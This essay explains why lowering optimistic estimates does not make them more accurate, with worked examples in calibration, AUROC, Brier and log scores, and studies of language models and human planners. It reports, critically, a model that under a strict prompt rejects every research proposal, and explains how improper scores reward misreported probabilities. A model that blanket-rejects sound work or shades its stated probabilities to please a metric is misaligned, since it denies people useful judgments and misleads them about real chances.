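# Why lower estimates are not more accurate estimates when evaluating optimism debiasing

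## What optimism debiasing tries to correct, and how its success is judged

Optimism debiasing is the attempt to correct a systematic tendency to estimate that good outcomes are more likely, or tasks quicker and cheaper, than they really are. Psychologists call this tendency optimism bias and have documented it in people for decades. Language models, the text-trained programs behind AI assistants, often show a similar bias when people ask them whether a plan will work. Researchers and developers therefore try to correct it through prompts (written instructions to the model) or further training.

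Suppose a small company wants to move its customer records to a new database within three months, and asks a model how likely it is to finish on time. The model answers 80%. Someone adds an instruction to be realistic, and the model answers 55%. Nothing in this exchange shows that the second answer is more accurate, though most people would count it as an improvement. The instruction contained no information about the database, the staff or the schedule. The 80% estimate will be closer to the outcome if the company finishes on time, and the 55% estimate will be closer if it doesn't. But a single outcome is little evidence of which estimate was better, because a plan with a true 55% chance of success still succeeds more often than it fails. Finding out which prompt gives more accurate estimates requires both answers for many plans, and a record of how each plan turned out.

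### The planning fallacy and the usual corrections

The best-known form of optimism bias is the planning fallacy, which Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named in *Intuitive Prediction*, a technical report published in 1979. People underestimate how long a project will take and what it will cost, even when they have missed many earlier schedules and even when they are penalized for guessing too low. Kahneman and Tversky argued that planners think about the parts of the current project and ignore how similar projects turned out. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but if there are ten independent ones at 5% each, the chance of avoiding them all is about 60%.

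Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, cite the Sydney Opera House. In 1957 its planners expected to finish early in 1963 for $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million.

The simplest correction is to warn the model. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) told a model that AI systems often lean optimistic and asked it to adjust.

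Another correction uses a reference class, meaning a set of similar past projects with known results. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, the forecaster starts from the class average and moves towards the intuitive estimate only as far as the accuracy of such intuitions justifies. Their example is an editor who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. Because the editor would pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, the corrected forecast keeps six tenths of the distance from the average, which gives 8,800 copies. If the editor had expected 1,000 copies, the correction would have raised the forecast to 2,200. The procedure moves estimates towards the class average from either side, so it lowers them as a group only if they were too high as a group.

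An essay on Read the Sequences, a site that hosts Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on rationality, gives the popular form of this advice, which is to ask how long similar projects took and accept an answer that "sounds hideously long". The reason to accept that answer is the record behind it, since an estimate with no record behind it can sound just as long. Kahneman and Tversky were more guarded, writing that past results do "not guarantee the accuracy of forecasts" and that nobody had yet evaluated their procedures systematically.

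The third common technique is the premortem, which Klein described for managers in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, everyone writes down reasons for the failure, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. If this works, the plan becomes more likely to succeed, so the accurate estimate of its chance of success may be higher after the premortem than before.

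A less optimistic estimate is a lower number for a probability of success, but a higher number for a duration or a cost. If the company in the example comes to expect fifteen weeks instead of ten, its forecast in weeks goes up and its estimated chance of meeting a three-month deadline goes down. Both changes express the same revision, and either new estimate can be too pessimistic.

### What accuracy consists of

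A plan's outcome is whether it succeeded by a criterion fixed beforehand, such as whether the records were in the new database by the agreed date. The base rate is the share of plans in a set that succeed. The overconfidence gap is the average estimated probability of success minus the base rate, and it is negative when the estimates are too pessimistic.

Errors can be large even when the gap is zero, since estimates may be far too high for some plans and far too low for others. Calibration is a stricter standard. It requires stated probabilities to match observed frequencies at every level, so that about 70% of plans rated 70% succeed, and about 30% of those rated 30%. A calibration curve plots the observed success rate against the stated probability, and expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between the two over groups of similar estimates. Kahneman and Tversky cite weather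 forecasters as close to perfectly calibrated, because the next day's temperature fell outside the ranges they gave about as often as they had said it would. Most people miss more than a quarter of the time when they give ranges they are 98% sure of.

Calibration does not measure discrimination, the ability to give higher estimates to cases that succeed than to cases that fail. Someone who knows that 60% of a company's projects succeed, and says 60% about every one of them, is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing among them. The editor's skill with pairs of manuscripts was discrimination. The usual measure, AUROC, is how often a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A forecaster can be badly biased and still discriminate well, as Buehler and colleagues found with students who finished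 their theses weeks later than predicted but in roughly the predicted order.

A scoring rule compares each estimate with its outcome and returns a number. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Using the plain distance between estimate and outcome as the penalty is not proper, because a forecaster who believes 70% does best on average by saying 100%. Squaring the distance removes that incentive, and the mean of the squared distances is the Brier score, where lower is better. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so the forecaster who says 60% for every plan scores worse than someone equally well calibrated who can also tell the plans apart. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes between two measures for language models, treating a lower Brier score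 as smaller error in the probabilities themselves and a higher AUROC as better separation of right answers from wrong ones.

An intervention can shift estimates uniformly or selectively. A uniform shift moves every estimate by about the same amount, whether the plan succeeds or fails. It keeps the plans in the same order, so discrimination is unchanged, and it can only improve or worsen calibration, the match between estimated probabilities and how often plans succeed. A selective shift lowers estimates more for plans that fail than for plans that succeed, which requires the intervention to reveal some real difference between them. Either kind of shift can lower the average estimate by 25 points, so the average alone doesn't show which one occurred.

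### The inference and its missing premises

The argument for many debiasing methods runs like this:

1. Estimates of this kind are known to be too high on average.
2. The intervention lowers them.
3. Therefore the new estimates are more accurate.

Buehler and colleagues found in 1994 that when students were asked for pessimistic forecasts, their forecasts became less biased on average but no more accurate. Concluding that lower estimates are more accurate therefore requires further premises, any of which can be false even if the others are true.

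First, the bias has to exist in this set of tasks. The evidence for the bias that step 1 treats as "known" usually comes from other tasks, other people or other models. Buehler and colleagues found that people tend to overestimate how long someone else will take to finish a task. Cho and Koshiyama measured how consistently 16 models treat success and failure, and found that 14 leaned optimistic and two leaned pessimistic. Warning either of the two pessimistic models against optimism would make it more pessimistic.

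The reduction also must not be too large. Telling people to "be realistic" implies that they should lower their estimates, but not by how much. Kahneman and Tversky raised this problem about a related correction, noting that urging people to widen their ranges does little and gives them no way to know how much wider to go. A reduction can overshoot slightly and still help. If estimates average 70% and the base rate is 60%, subtracting 15 points from every estimate brings the average to 55%, which is closer to the base rate than before, but subtracting 25 brings it to 45%, which is further away. The bias may often be so large that almost any plausible reduction helps, but supporting that claim requires outcomes from the same tasks or very similar ones.

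Finally, debiasing must not make the ranking of the cases less accurate. For example, an instruction to be critical might make a model lower its scores for every plan that openly lists its risks, but not for vague plans. The average score could then exactly match the base rate, and an investor who backs the ten highest-rated plans would still do worse than before.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how far results can diverge under one instruction. The researchers took 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, removed the results, and asked 12 language models whether each proposal was methodologically sound. Reviewers' scores were used to label 641 proposals sound and 458 weak. The researchers then repeated the test with an instruction to answer "low" unless the idea and the experimental design were clearly strong. The table gives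 the share of proposals approved under the standard and then the strict prompt, with macro F1, a score that averages performance on the two classes.

| | Weak proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 models | 74.0% → 19.9% | 91.8% → 36.2% | 54.9 → 51.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 35.4% → 0% | 74.6% → 0% | 69.6 → 29.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 71.8% → 27.8% | 97.2% → 66.4% | 60.2 → 69.1 |

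The strict prompt reduced approvals by an average of 54 points for weak proposals and 56 points for sound ones, a nearly uniform shift. The share of correct verdicts fell from about 64% to a little over 54%, so the prompt would look successful only if the weak proposals were considered alone. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, so its verdicts no longer distinguished weak ones from sound ones. Claude Opus 4.6 shifted more selectively, with approvals falling by 44 points for weak proposals and 31 for sound ones. Its judgment improved, but a test that only counted approvals would have ranked it below GPT-5.4.

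The labels are imperfect because the conference reviewers had read the full papers, including the results, and Ho and colleagues dropped proposals with middling scores. As a check, 12 researchers judged 327 of the proposals without seeing results. Under the standard prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers found unsound, so the initial optimism looks real. GPT-5.4's collapse does not depend on the labels, because a judge that rejects every proposal cannot distinguish sound proposals from unsound ones, however they are labelled.

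If running a flawed experiment is far worse than dropping a good one, a laboratory has reason to require a higher probability before going ahead, and might accept losing some good proposals as a result. This doesn't justify using the strict prompt to understate the probability itself.

The same trouble appears with mechanical problems, some of them deliberately flawed. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) describes a prompt that awards one point for a right answer, deducts nine for a wrong one and gives zero for declining to solve. With this prompt, models rejected more of the flawed problems, but Haiku also flagged 16 of 20 valid ones. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), telling coding agents to look for bugs improved their calibration, but the effect on discrimination varied by model.

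Stated confidence seems easy to move in either direction. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a prompt's tone can raise the confidence a model expresses without making that confidence track the model's internal probabilities any better. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) changed the response scale on probability problems with known answers. Answers that matched percentage cues, a symptom of bias, became much rarer, but the error against the correct probabilities grew.

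### Why tests so often stop at the direction

A direction-only test records whether estimates became less optimistic, without comparing them with outcomes. Such tests can show when a correction leaves estimates unchanged, but they are common mostly because outcomes are hard to get. The outcome of a building project is known only years after the estimate. Learning whether a research proposal works means running it, and people want a judgment in advance to save that labour and computing time.

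Many evaluations avoid the problem by using plans that nobody will carry out. Cho and Koshiyama deliberately wrote scenarios for which "no ground-truth resolution exists", to isolate the direction of a model's lean from its calibration error. Such scenarios can show whether a model leans, but not whether a correction brought its estimates closer to the truth.

Research on the premortem has mostly measured confidence too. Collins's *The premortem* calls the academic literature thin and summarises a 2010 experiment in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an influenza outbreak. Those who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence as those who listed its drawbacks, and the experimenters counted this in the technique's favour. *Problems with Premortems*, a 2021 poster by Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, likewise treated lower confidence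 as reduced overconfidence, across studies with 2,345 participants. Participants who did a premortem were no more likely than the others to act to improve their results, and they blamed their imagined failures more on luck and other things outside their control.

Real plans are also difficult to evaluate because their outcomes are not missing at random. Companies carry out the plans they rate highly and drop the rest. When a correction lowers a good plan's estimate below the company's threshold, the company never carries out the plan, so it never sees the success that would have shown the lower estimate was wrong.

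## Ten plans with known outcomes, scored five ways

The difference between a lower estimate and a more accurate one is easiest to check on an example small enough to work by hand, so the plans and outcomes here are invented. A company asks a model for the chance that each of ten plans will succeed, then carries out all ten regardless of the estimates, so it learns every outcome. Four plans succeed and six fail. The model's estimates average 0.77 against a base rate of 0.40, so it is much too optimistic about these plans, with an overconfidence gap of 0.37.

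The company tries four corrections. The first subtracts 0.37, the size of the gap, from every estimate. The second makes the model so pessimistic that it answers 10% for every plan. The third makes it answer 40% for every plan, which matches the base rate. The fourth points the model to real weaknesses in the plans, which shifts its estimates selectively.

| | Estimates for the four successes | Estimates for the six failures |
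|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 |
| Minus 0.37 | 0.53, 0.53, 0.43, 0.43 | 0.53, 0.43, 0.33, 0.33, 0.23, 0.23 |
| 10% for every plan | 0.1 each | 0.1 each |
| 40% for every plan | 0.4 each | 0.4 each |
| Selective shift | 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |

The five sets of estimates score as follows against the outcomes. Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score, and higher is better for AUROC.

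| | Mean estimate | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.325 |
| Minus 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.224 | 0.83 | 0.188 |
| 10% for every plan | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.330 |
| 40% for every plan | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| Selective shift | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.046 |

A direction-only test uses only the first column of numbers. The flat 10% is the best correction by that measure, lowering the average by 67 points, but it has the worst Brier score of the five. It scores marginally worse than the uncorrected model, though the difference is too small to mean much. If one fewer plan had succeeded, the flat 10% would have easily beaten the original. The other three corrections all lower the average to 0.40, so a direction-only test can't distinguish them, although their Brier scores range from 0.046 to 0.240.

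### Where the numbers come from

Write p for an estimate and y for the outcome, with y = 1 for a success and y = 0 for a failure. Over N plans,

Brier score = (1/N) × the sum of (p − y)².

For the original estimates, the four successes contribute 0.01, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04, and the six failures contribute 0.81, 0.64, 0.49, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.36. The total is 3.25, almost all of it from the failures, and dividing by ten gives 0.325. With the flat 10%, each success contributes 0.81, so the four successes account for 3.24 of a total of 3.30. The company's total error is about the same size, but it now comes mostly from underestimating the plans that succeeded instead of overestimating the ones that failed.

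The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau could not improve by "playing the system", that is, forecasting something other than what they expected. His example also had ten cases, with rain in three of them. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42 and a constant 20% would have scored 0.44. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice those of the formula above.) The forecasters beat the constant 30% because they could tell wet periods from dry ones.

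AUROC compares every success with every failure:

AUROC = (pairs in which the success has the higher estimate + half the ties) / (number of successes × number of failures).

AUROC compares each of the four successes with each of the six failures, which makes 24 pairs. In the original estimates, each success rated 0.9 ranks above five failures and ties with one, and each success rated 0.8 ranks above four, ties with one and ranks below one. Counting ties as half, the total is 20 out of 24, or 0.83. Subtracting 0.37 from every estimate leaves AUROC unchanged. When every plan has the same estimate, all 24 pairs are ties and AUROC is 0.50. After the selective shift, the lowest success is at 0.7 and the highest failure is at 0.3, so AUROC is a perfect 1.00. Dividing all those estimates by a hundred would give the best plan only a 0.8% chance of success, but AUROC would still be 1.00 because it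 depends only on the order of the estimates.

ECE puts plans with similar estimates into groups. If group k holds nₖ of the N plans, then

ECE = the sum over groups of (nₖ/N) × |success rate in group k − mean estimate in group k|.

Here each ECE group contains the plans with the same estimate. Of the three plans originally estimated at 0.9, two succeeded, a rate of 0.67. The difference of 0.23, weighted by three tenths, contributes 0.07 to ECE. Two of the three plans at 0.8 also succeeded, and this group contributes 0.04. All the plans at 0.7 and 0.6 failed, contributing 0.14 and 0.12. The total is 0.37, the same as the overconfidence gap, because every group's estimate was too high. Subtracting 0.37 from every estimate makes the top two groups too pessimistic and leaves the bottom two too optimistic. The mean estimate then matches the overall success rate, but ECE falls only to 0.224.

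### Why ECE puts the uninformative answer first

The flat 40% has an ECE of zero because it gives every plan the base rate. The selective shift has an ECE of 0.20 because its estimates are not extreme enough. Every plan rated 0.7 or 0.8 succeeded, and every plan rated 0.3 or below failed. A company that looked only at ECE would choose the flat 40%, which doesn't distinguish between plans, over the selective shift, which rates every successful plan above every failed one.

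Statisticians have known this for decades, and people who use ECE generally know it too. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, notes that ECE is not a proper scoring rule and that models with no information can trivially minimise it, but that a very high ECE does indicate a problem. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) acknowledges that when most answers are right, a predictor that is always highly confident can get a deceptively low ECE. It still reports ECE, partly because earlier work used it as the standard baseline.

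Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example in which knowing the truth makes the score worse. The chance of an event varies from case to case between one third and two thirds. One forecaster reports the exact chance each time, and another always says 50%. As cases accumulate, the second forecaster's ECE shrinks towards zero, while the first's stays at one third or more. No two of the first forecaster's forecasts are equal, so each case forms its own group, with an observed frequency of 0 or 1, at least a third away from the forecast. Hartline and colleagues also prove that, under every calibration measure then known, replacing a set of forecasts with their average never makes the score worse, whatever the outcomes. They designed a new measure that gives the best expected score to forecasters who report the true probabilities. On the ten plans,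 even that measure would give the flat 40% a perfect zero, because it still measures calibration and the flat 40% is calibrated.

ECE is also unstable. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) shows this by moving a constant forecast of one half very slightly in opposite directions for two cases. The same happens with the ten plans if the model gives 0.401 for each success and 0.399 for each failure instead of a flat 40%. ECE jumps from 0 to 0.479, because every plan in the 0.401 group succeeded and every plan in the 0.399 group failed. AUROC rises from 0.50 to 1.00. The Brier score barely changes, from 0.240 to 0.239, which seems the most sensible of the three changes when each forecast moved by only a tenth of a percentage point.

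The usual remedy is to use wider groups, but then the ECE depends on their width. With the estimates reduced by 0.37, grouping equal estimates gives an ECE of 0.224. Using two groups, above and below 0.5, gives 0.082, and a single group gives 0 because the average estimate equals the base rate. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes how errors in opposite directions cancel out within a group. In narrow groups, a success rate computed from two or three plans is mostly luck. A reported drop in ECE after debiasing is therefore hard to interpret without the grouping, the number of cases and some measure of discrimination.

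### How far a uniform shift can help

Suppose a correction subtracts the same amount d from every estimate. The squared error for one plan becomes (p − d − y)², which expands to

(p − y)² − 2d(p − y) + d².

Averaged over all the plans, the first term is the old Brier score. The average of p − y is the overconfidence gap; call it b. So

new Brier score − old Brier score = d² − 2db.

The correction therefore helps only when d lies between 0 and 2b. It helps most at d = b, where the score falls by b². For the ten plans, b is 0.37, so the best correction lowers the Brier score by 0.137, from 0.325 to 0.188. The formula assumes that no estimate reaches zero, since a probability can't go below that.

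The range from 0 to 2b is wide when the bias is large. The lowest original estimate is 0.6, so the company could subtract up to 0.6 from every estimate without any going below 0. The average would then be 0.17, far too low for plans that succeed 40% of the time, but the Brier score would be 0.241, much better than the original. This is the best argument for a direction-only test, though it depends on outcomes having already shown that the gap is large.

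The defence fails when the gap is small. Suppose the model gives the same ten estimates for a second batch of plans, and all succeed except the two rated 0.6. The base rate is 0.80 and the gap is −0.03, so the estimates were already slightly too low. Their Brier score is 0.105. Subtracting 0.37 from every estimate raises it to 0.264, about two and a half times the original error. A direction-only test gives the same result for both batches, because the estimates before and after the correction are identical and only the outcomes differ.

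Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, broke the Brier score down in a way that shows why a uniform shift can do so little:

Brier score = variance of the outcomes + variance of the estimates + b² − 2 × covariance of estimates and outcomes.

For the original estimates this comes to 0.240 + 0.012 + 0.137 − 0.064 = 0.325. Subtracting a constant from every estimate can change only b². The selective shift also brings b² to zero, but it raises the last term from 0.064 to 0.280 because the estimates now rise and fall with the outcomes. That improvement outweighs the increase in the variance of the estimates from 0.012 to 0.086. Yates thought that the covariance measured "the heart of forecasting skill", and he complained that research emphasised calibration at its expense. Real interventions seldom shift every estimate by exactly the same amount, though an instruction to look for bugs has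 come close with coding agents.

### Honest reports, and a score that punishes them

Comparing prompts by a score, or training on one, pushes a model towards whatever improves that score, so it matters whether the score is proper.

Take a forecaster who believes that a plan has chance q of succeeding and who reports x. By the forecaster's own lights, the squared penalty will be (1 − x)² with probability q and x² with probability 1 − q. The expected penalty is

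q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = (x − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (x − q)² is zero only when x = q, so the best strategy is always to report the belief itself. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call scoring rules with this property strictly proper in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a standard reference that became a journal article in 2007. A forecaster who believes 70% but says 50% to sound prudent can expect to score 0.04 worse per forecast than by reporting 70%.

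The other common proper rule is the log score:

log score = −ln p if the plan succeeds, −ln(1 − p) if it fails.

In this form, lower is better. The expected penalty for reporting x while believing q is −q ln x − (1 − q) ln(1 − x). Its slope is (1 − q)/(1 − x) − q/x, which is negative when x is below q, zero when x equals q and positive when x is above q, so the expected penalty is again lowest only when the report matches the belief. The average log scores for the ten plans are 0.228 for the selective shift, 0.560 for the subtraction, 0.673 for the flat 40%, 0.881 for the original estimates and 0.984 for the flat 10%. The order is the same as under the Brier score, but the flat 10% now scores clearly worse than the original estimates, because giving a 10% chance to a plan that succeeds incurs a penalty of 2.30.

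The Brier and log scores differ most for estimates near 0% or 100%. If the model had answered 0% for every plan, its Brier score would be 0.40 and its log score infinite, because four of the plans succeeded. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) notes that some people object to this severity, and that the log score is good at exposing overconfident forecasts. That gives evaluators a reason to report the log score if they worry that a strict prompt will make a model dismiss feasible plans outright. But a single estimate of zero can outweigh the results for a thousand other plans, so the log score shouldn't be the only one reported.

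Mean absolute error, the average of |p − y|, seems a natural alternative to both, and is easier to explain to a manager. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) uses it as the textbook example of an improper rule. The expected penalty, which *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) also derives, is

q(1 − x) + (1 − q)x = q + (1 − 2q)x.

This is a straight line in the report x, so its lowest point is always at one end. The best report is 0 when q is below one half and 1 when q is above one half, as Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) also find in *Properization*.

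Mean absolute error favors pessimism on these ten plans. The original estimates have an error of 0.49, the flat 10% has 0.42, the subtraction has 0.416, and answering 0% to everything has 0.40. The selective shift is still best at 0.20, but answering 0% is the best of the corrections that add no information about the plans. Subtracting d from every estimate adds d to the error on each success and takes d off the error on each failure, so the average changes by d × (2 × base rate − 1) as long as no estimate reaches zero. With four successes in ten, every 10 points subtracted reduce the error by 2 points, regardless of the size of the bias and even if the estimates were perfectly calibrated before. An evaluator using mean absolute error would therefore find that nearly any discouraging prompt "improves accuracy" on hard tasks, where most attempts fail, and that encouragement does so on easy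 tasks, where most succeed. This problem doesn't apply to absolute error for durations, where the forecast is a number of days.

### Splitting the error into parts

The standard way to separate calibration from discrimination within the Brier score is a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability and resolution are both calculated by grouping plans that have the same estimate. Reliability is the weighted average of (estimate − success rate in the group)². It is similar to ECE but squares the gaps, and lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the weighted average of (success rate in the group − base rate)², and higher is better. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, so it depends on the plans and not on the forecaster.

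Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that these terms are differences between Brier scores. Recalibration replaces each original estimate with the success rate of its group, so estimates of 0.9 and 0.8 become 0.67, and those of 0.7 and 0.6 become 0. The recalibrated estimates have a Brier score of 0.133. Reliability is the amount by which recalibration lowers the score, 0.325 − 0.133 = 0.192. Uncertainty is the score from forecasting the base rate for every plan, 0.240. Resolution is the difference between that score and the recalibrated one, 0.240 − 0.133 = 0.107.

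| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.192 | 0.107 | 0.240 | 0.325 |
| Minus 0.37 | 0.055 | 0.107 | 0.240 | 0.188 |
| 10% for every plan | 0.090 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.330 |
| 40% for every plan | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Selective shift | 0.046 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.046 |

The subtraction removes most of the reliability error without changing the resolution. The two flat answers reduce the resolution to zero. The flat 10% roughly halves the reliability error, but the loss of resolution slightly outweighs that gain. The selective shift sorts the plans correctly, so its resolution equals the uncertainty, the highest possible for this batch. Its only remaining error is that its estimates are too far from 0% and 100%.

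Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in forecast verification, explain that anyone with a record of past forecasts and outcomes can correct reliability afterwards by statistics alone, but that no such correction can improve resolution. So a company that has kept records may not need a debiasing prompt for reliability. Recalibrating the original estimates gets the Brier score to 0.133, better than subtracting the exact gap. That score overstates how well recalibration works, because it uses the outcomes of the same ten plans. In practice the company would have to learn the adjustment from earlier plans and hope that it carried over. To get from 0.133 to the selective shift's 0.046, the model has to learn more about the plans themselves.

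Resolution doesn't measure whether the higher estimates went to the plans that succeeded. A model that gave 20% to every success and 80% to every failure would have perfect resolution, because its estimates would separate the two groups completely, but its AUROC would be 0. The mistake would still show in the sum of Murphy's terms, because the reliability error would be very large. Siegert notes that the terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score when a group contains unequal estimates, as it usually does with real data.

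Brier scores from different sets of cases are not directly comparable, because the uncertainty term depends on the base rate. Yates imagines two diagnosticians, one scoring 0.13 and the other 0.23. Only 10% of the first doctor's patients have the disease, against 45% of the second's. Quoting the base rate to every patient would have scored 0.09 in the first practice and about 0.25 in the second. The first doctor therefore has the better score but did worse than a constant forecast, while the second did slightly better than one. Similarly, a debiased model that scores 0.15 on a new set of tasks, after an undebiased one scored 0.20 on an old set, may only have had easier tasks. Meteorologists often report a skill score, the proportion by which a forecast improves on a reference such as the base rate. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying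 score is proper, although for the Brier score the incentive to misreport fades as the number of forecasts grows.

### What the estimates are worth in a decision

Suppose the company now uses the estimates to choose among the ten plans. It accepts every plan rated 0.5 or higher, gains 1 for each accepted plan that succeeds and loses 1 for each that fails. If the estimates are accurate, 0.5 is the right threshold, because a plan with probability p of success has an expected value of 2p − 1.

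| | Plans accepted | Successes among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 4 | −2 |
| Minus 0.37 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 10% for every plan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% for every plan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selective shift | 4 | 4 | +4 |

The flat 10% does better than the original estimates here despite its worse Brier score, because it leads to rejecting every plan and most of these plans fail. In the second batch, where eight of ten plans succeed, rejecting every plan forgoes the +6 that acting on the original estimates would have earned. Acting on the subtracted estimates would have earned +3, because it meant turning down five good plans along with the two bad ones.

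Subtracting 0.37 changes the decision in the first batch only because the threshold stays at 0.5. If the company keeps the original estimates and raises the threshold to 0.87, it accepts the same three plans and gets the same total of +1. A threshold of 0.8 would be better, because the company would accept six plans, four of which succeed, for a total of +2. It could get the same result by subtracting 0.3 instead of 0.37, though this leaves the average slightly too high and makes the Brier score slightly worse, at 0.193. Matching the average to the base rate is therefore not the best uniform shift for this decision.

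The disagreement arises because the Brier score covers many decisions at once. Gneiting and Raftery, drawing on earlier work by Mark Schervish, show that it gives equal weight to every possible balance between the penalty for accepting a failure and the penalty for rejecting a success. At a given threshold t, each accepted plan that fails receives a penalty of t, and each rejected plan that succeeds receives a penalty of 1 − t. The Brier score is twice the average penalty per plan over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A company that knows its own stakes cares about one threshold, or a narrow band of them, and should check its results there as well.

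The company should also be wary of replacing a biased forecaster with a calibrated one. The flat 40% has a better Brier score than the original estimates, 0.240 against 0.325, and a perfect ECE. But any threshold accepts either all ten plans or none of them, so the most the company can make with it is 0. With the original estimates, it makes +2 at a threshold of 0.8. No other threshold does better, because two of the failed plans have estimates of 0.9 and 0.8, the same as the successes. The company would need other information to tell those two plans from the good ones, since subtracting from the estimates or raising the threshold can't separate them.

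## Longer forecasts, padded schedules and fixed margins in human planning

Project managers often recommend backward planning to correct optimistic schedules. The planner starts from the finished project and lists the steps in reverse order, back to the present. In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) ran what they believed were the first experiments on this method. In each of four studies, they randomly assigned people to plan backward, forward or with no instruction about order, and then asked them when they expected to finish.

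Backward planners predicted later finishing times in all four studies. In Study 1, 232 students imagined that it was 2 p.m. and that they had a dinner date at 8. Backward planners expected to be ready 31 minutes early, while the other two groups expected to be ready 43 and 45 minutes early. In Study 2, 136 students imagined a twelve-page paper due in two weeks, with extra marks for every day it was early. Backward planners expected to finish 2.3 days early on average, compared with 3.4 and 3.8 days in the other groups. Study 3 used real projects that 147 students had to finish within a month. Backward planners expected to finish these 2.8 days early on average, compared with 3.9 and 4.0 days in the other groups.

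These three studies tested only the direction in which forecasts moved. They could not test accuracy, because nobody carried out the imagined tasks and Wiese and colleagues did not record when the students in Study 3 finished. They therefore claim in the abstract that forecasts were later in all four studies but that bias fell only in Study 4. In that study, 187 people recruited online each chose a real project due within two weeks. Two weeks later, 161 of them answered a follow-up questionnaire, and 125 had finished. The table gives their results in days before the deadline.

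| | Backward | Forward | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who finished | 44 | 43 | 38 |
| Average forecast | 2.82 | 3.91 | 3.00 |
| Average actual finish | 2.64 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| Average error (too optimistic) | 0.18 | 1.93 | 1.21 |
| Standard deviation of errors | 2.60 | 3.29 | 2.62 |

Backward planners had almost no bias on average, and the difference from the other groups was statistically significant. Compared with the other two groups combined, they forecast finishing about 0.66 days later and actually finished about 0.75 days earlier, so roughly half of the improvement came from getting the work done sooner. Neither difference was significant on its own, so this split is uncertain. Wiese and colleagues attribute the improvement to the later forecasts and write that backward planning had no corresponding effect on when people finished, which their figures only partly support.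 If backward planning does help people finish earlier, that is a good reason to use it, but finishing earlier doesn't make them better forecasters.

Wiese and colleagues also checked how well individual forecasts tracked the results, using the slope relating actual to predicted finishing times. A slope of 1 would mean that people who predicted finishing a day earlier than others finished a day earlier on average. The overall slope was 0.30. Their coefficients imply slopes of about 0.44 for backward planners and 0.23 for everyone else. That difference would be a real improvement in telling quick projects from slow ones, but the evidence for it is weak. The paper reports a t-statistic of 1.61 with a two-tailed p-value below 0.06, but the two-tailed p-value for that statistic is about 0.11.

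They did not report the average size of the errors, but the table contains enough to calculate a root-mean-square error, which measures the typical miss and, like the Brier score, penalises large misses most. This error is about 2.6 days for backward planners, 2.9 for people given no instruction and 3.8 for forward planners. Backward planners were much more accurate than forward planners, but only slightly more accurate than people given no instruction, which is the usual situation. These figures leave out the 36 people who answered the follow-up but had not finished, and who were probably among the most over-optimistic.

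Little evidence suggests that the later forecasts came from better information about the projects. Backward planners reported more new insights in three of the four studies, but the imaginary dinner date was the only case in which those insights statistically accounted for any of the shift. Starting at the deadline may have pulled forecasts towards it. Wiese and colleagues accept that this could have contributed but doubt it is the whole explanation, because participants wrote out a full plan before giving a date.

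### When the first forecast is not too optimistic

The people in Study 4 were too optimistic about when they would finish, but not about how much work was involved. They predicted 17.4 hours of work on average and later reported 17.3. Most of their optimism must therefore have concerned things outside the task, such as interruptions, other commitments and putting the work off. Telling them to allow more working hours would have raised an average estimate that was already accurate.

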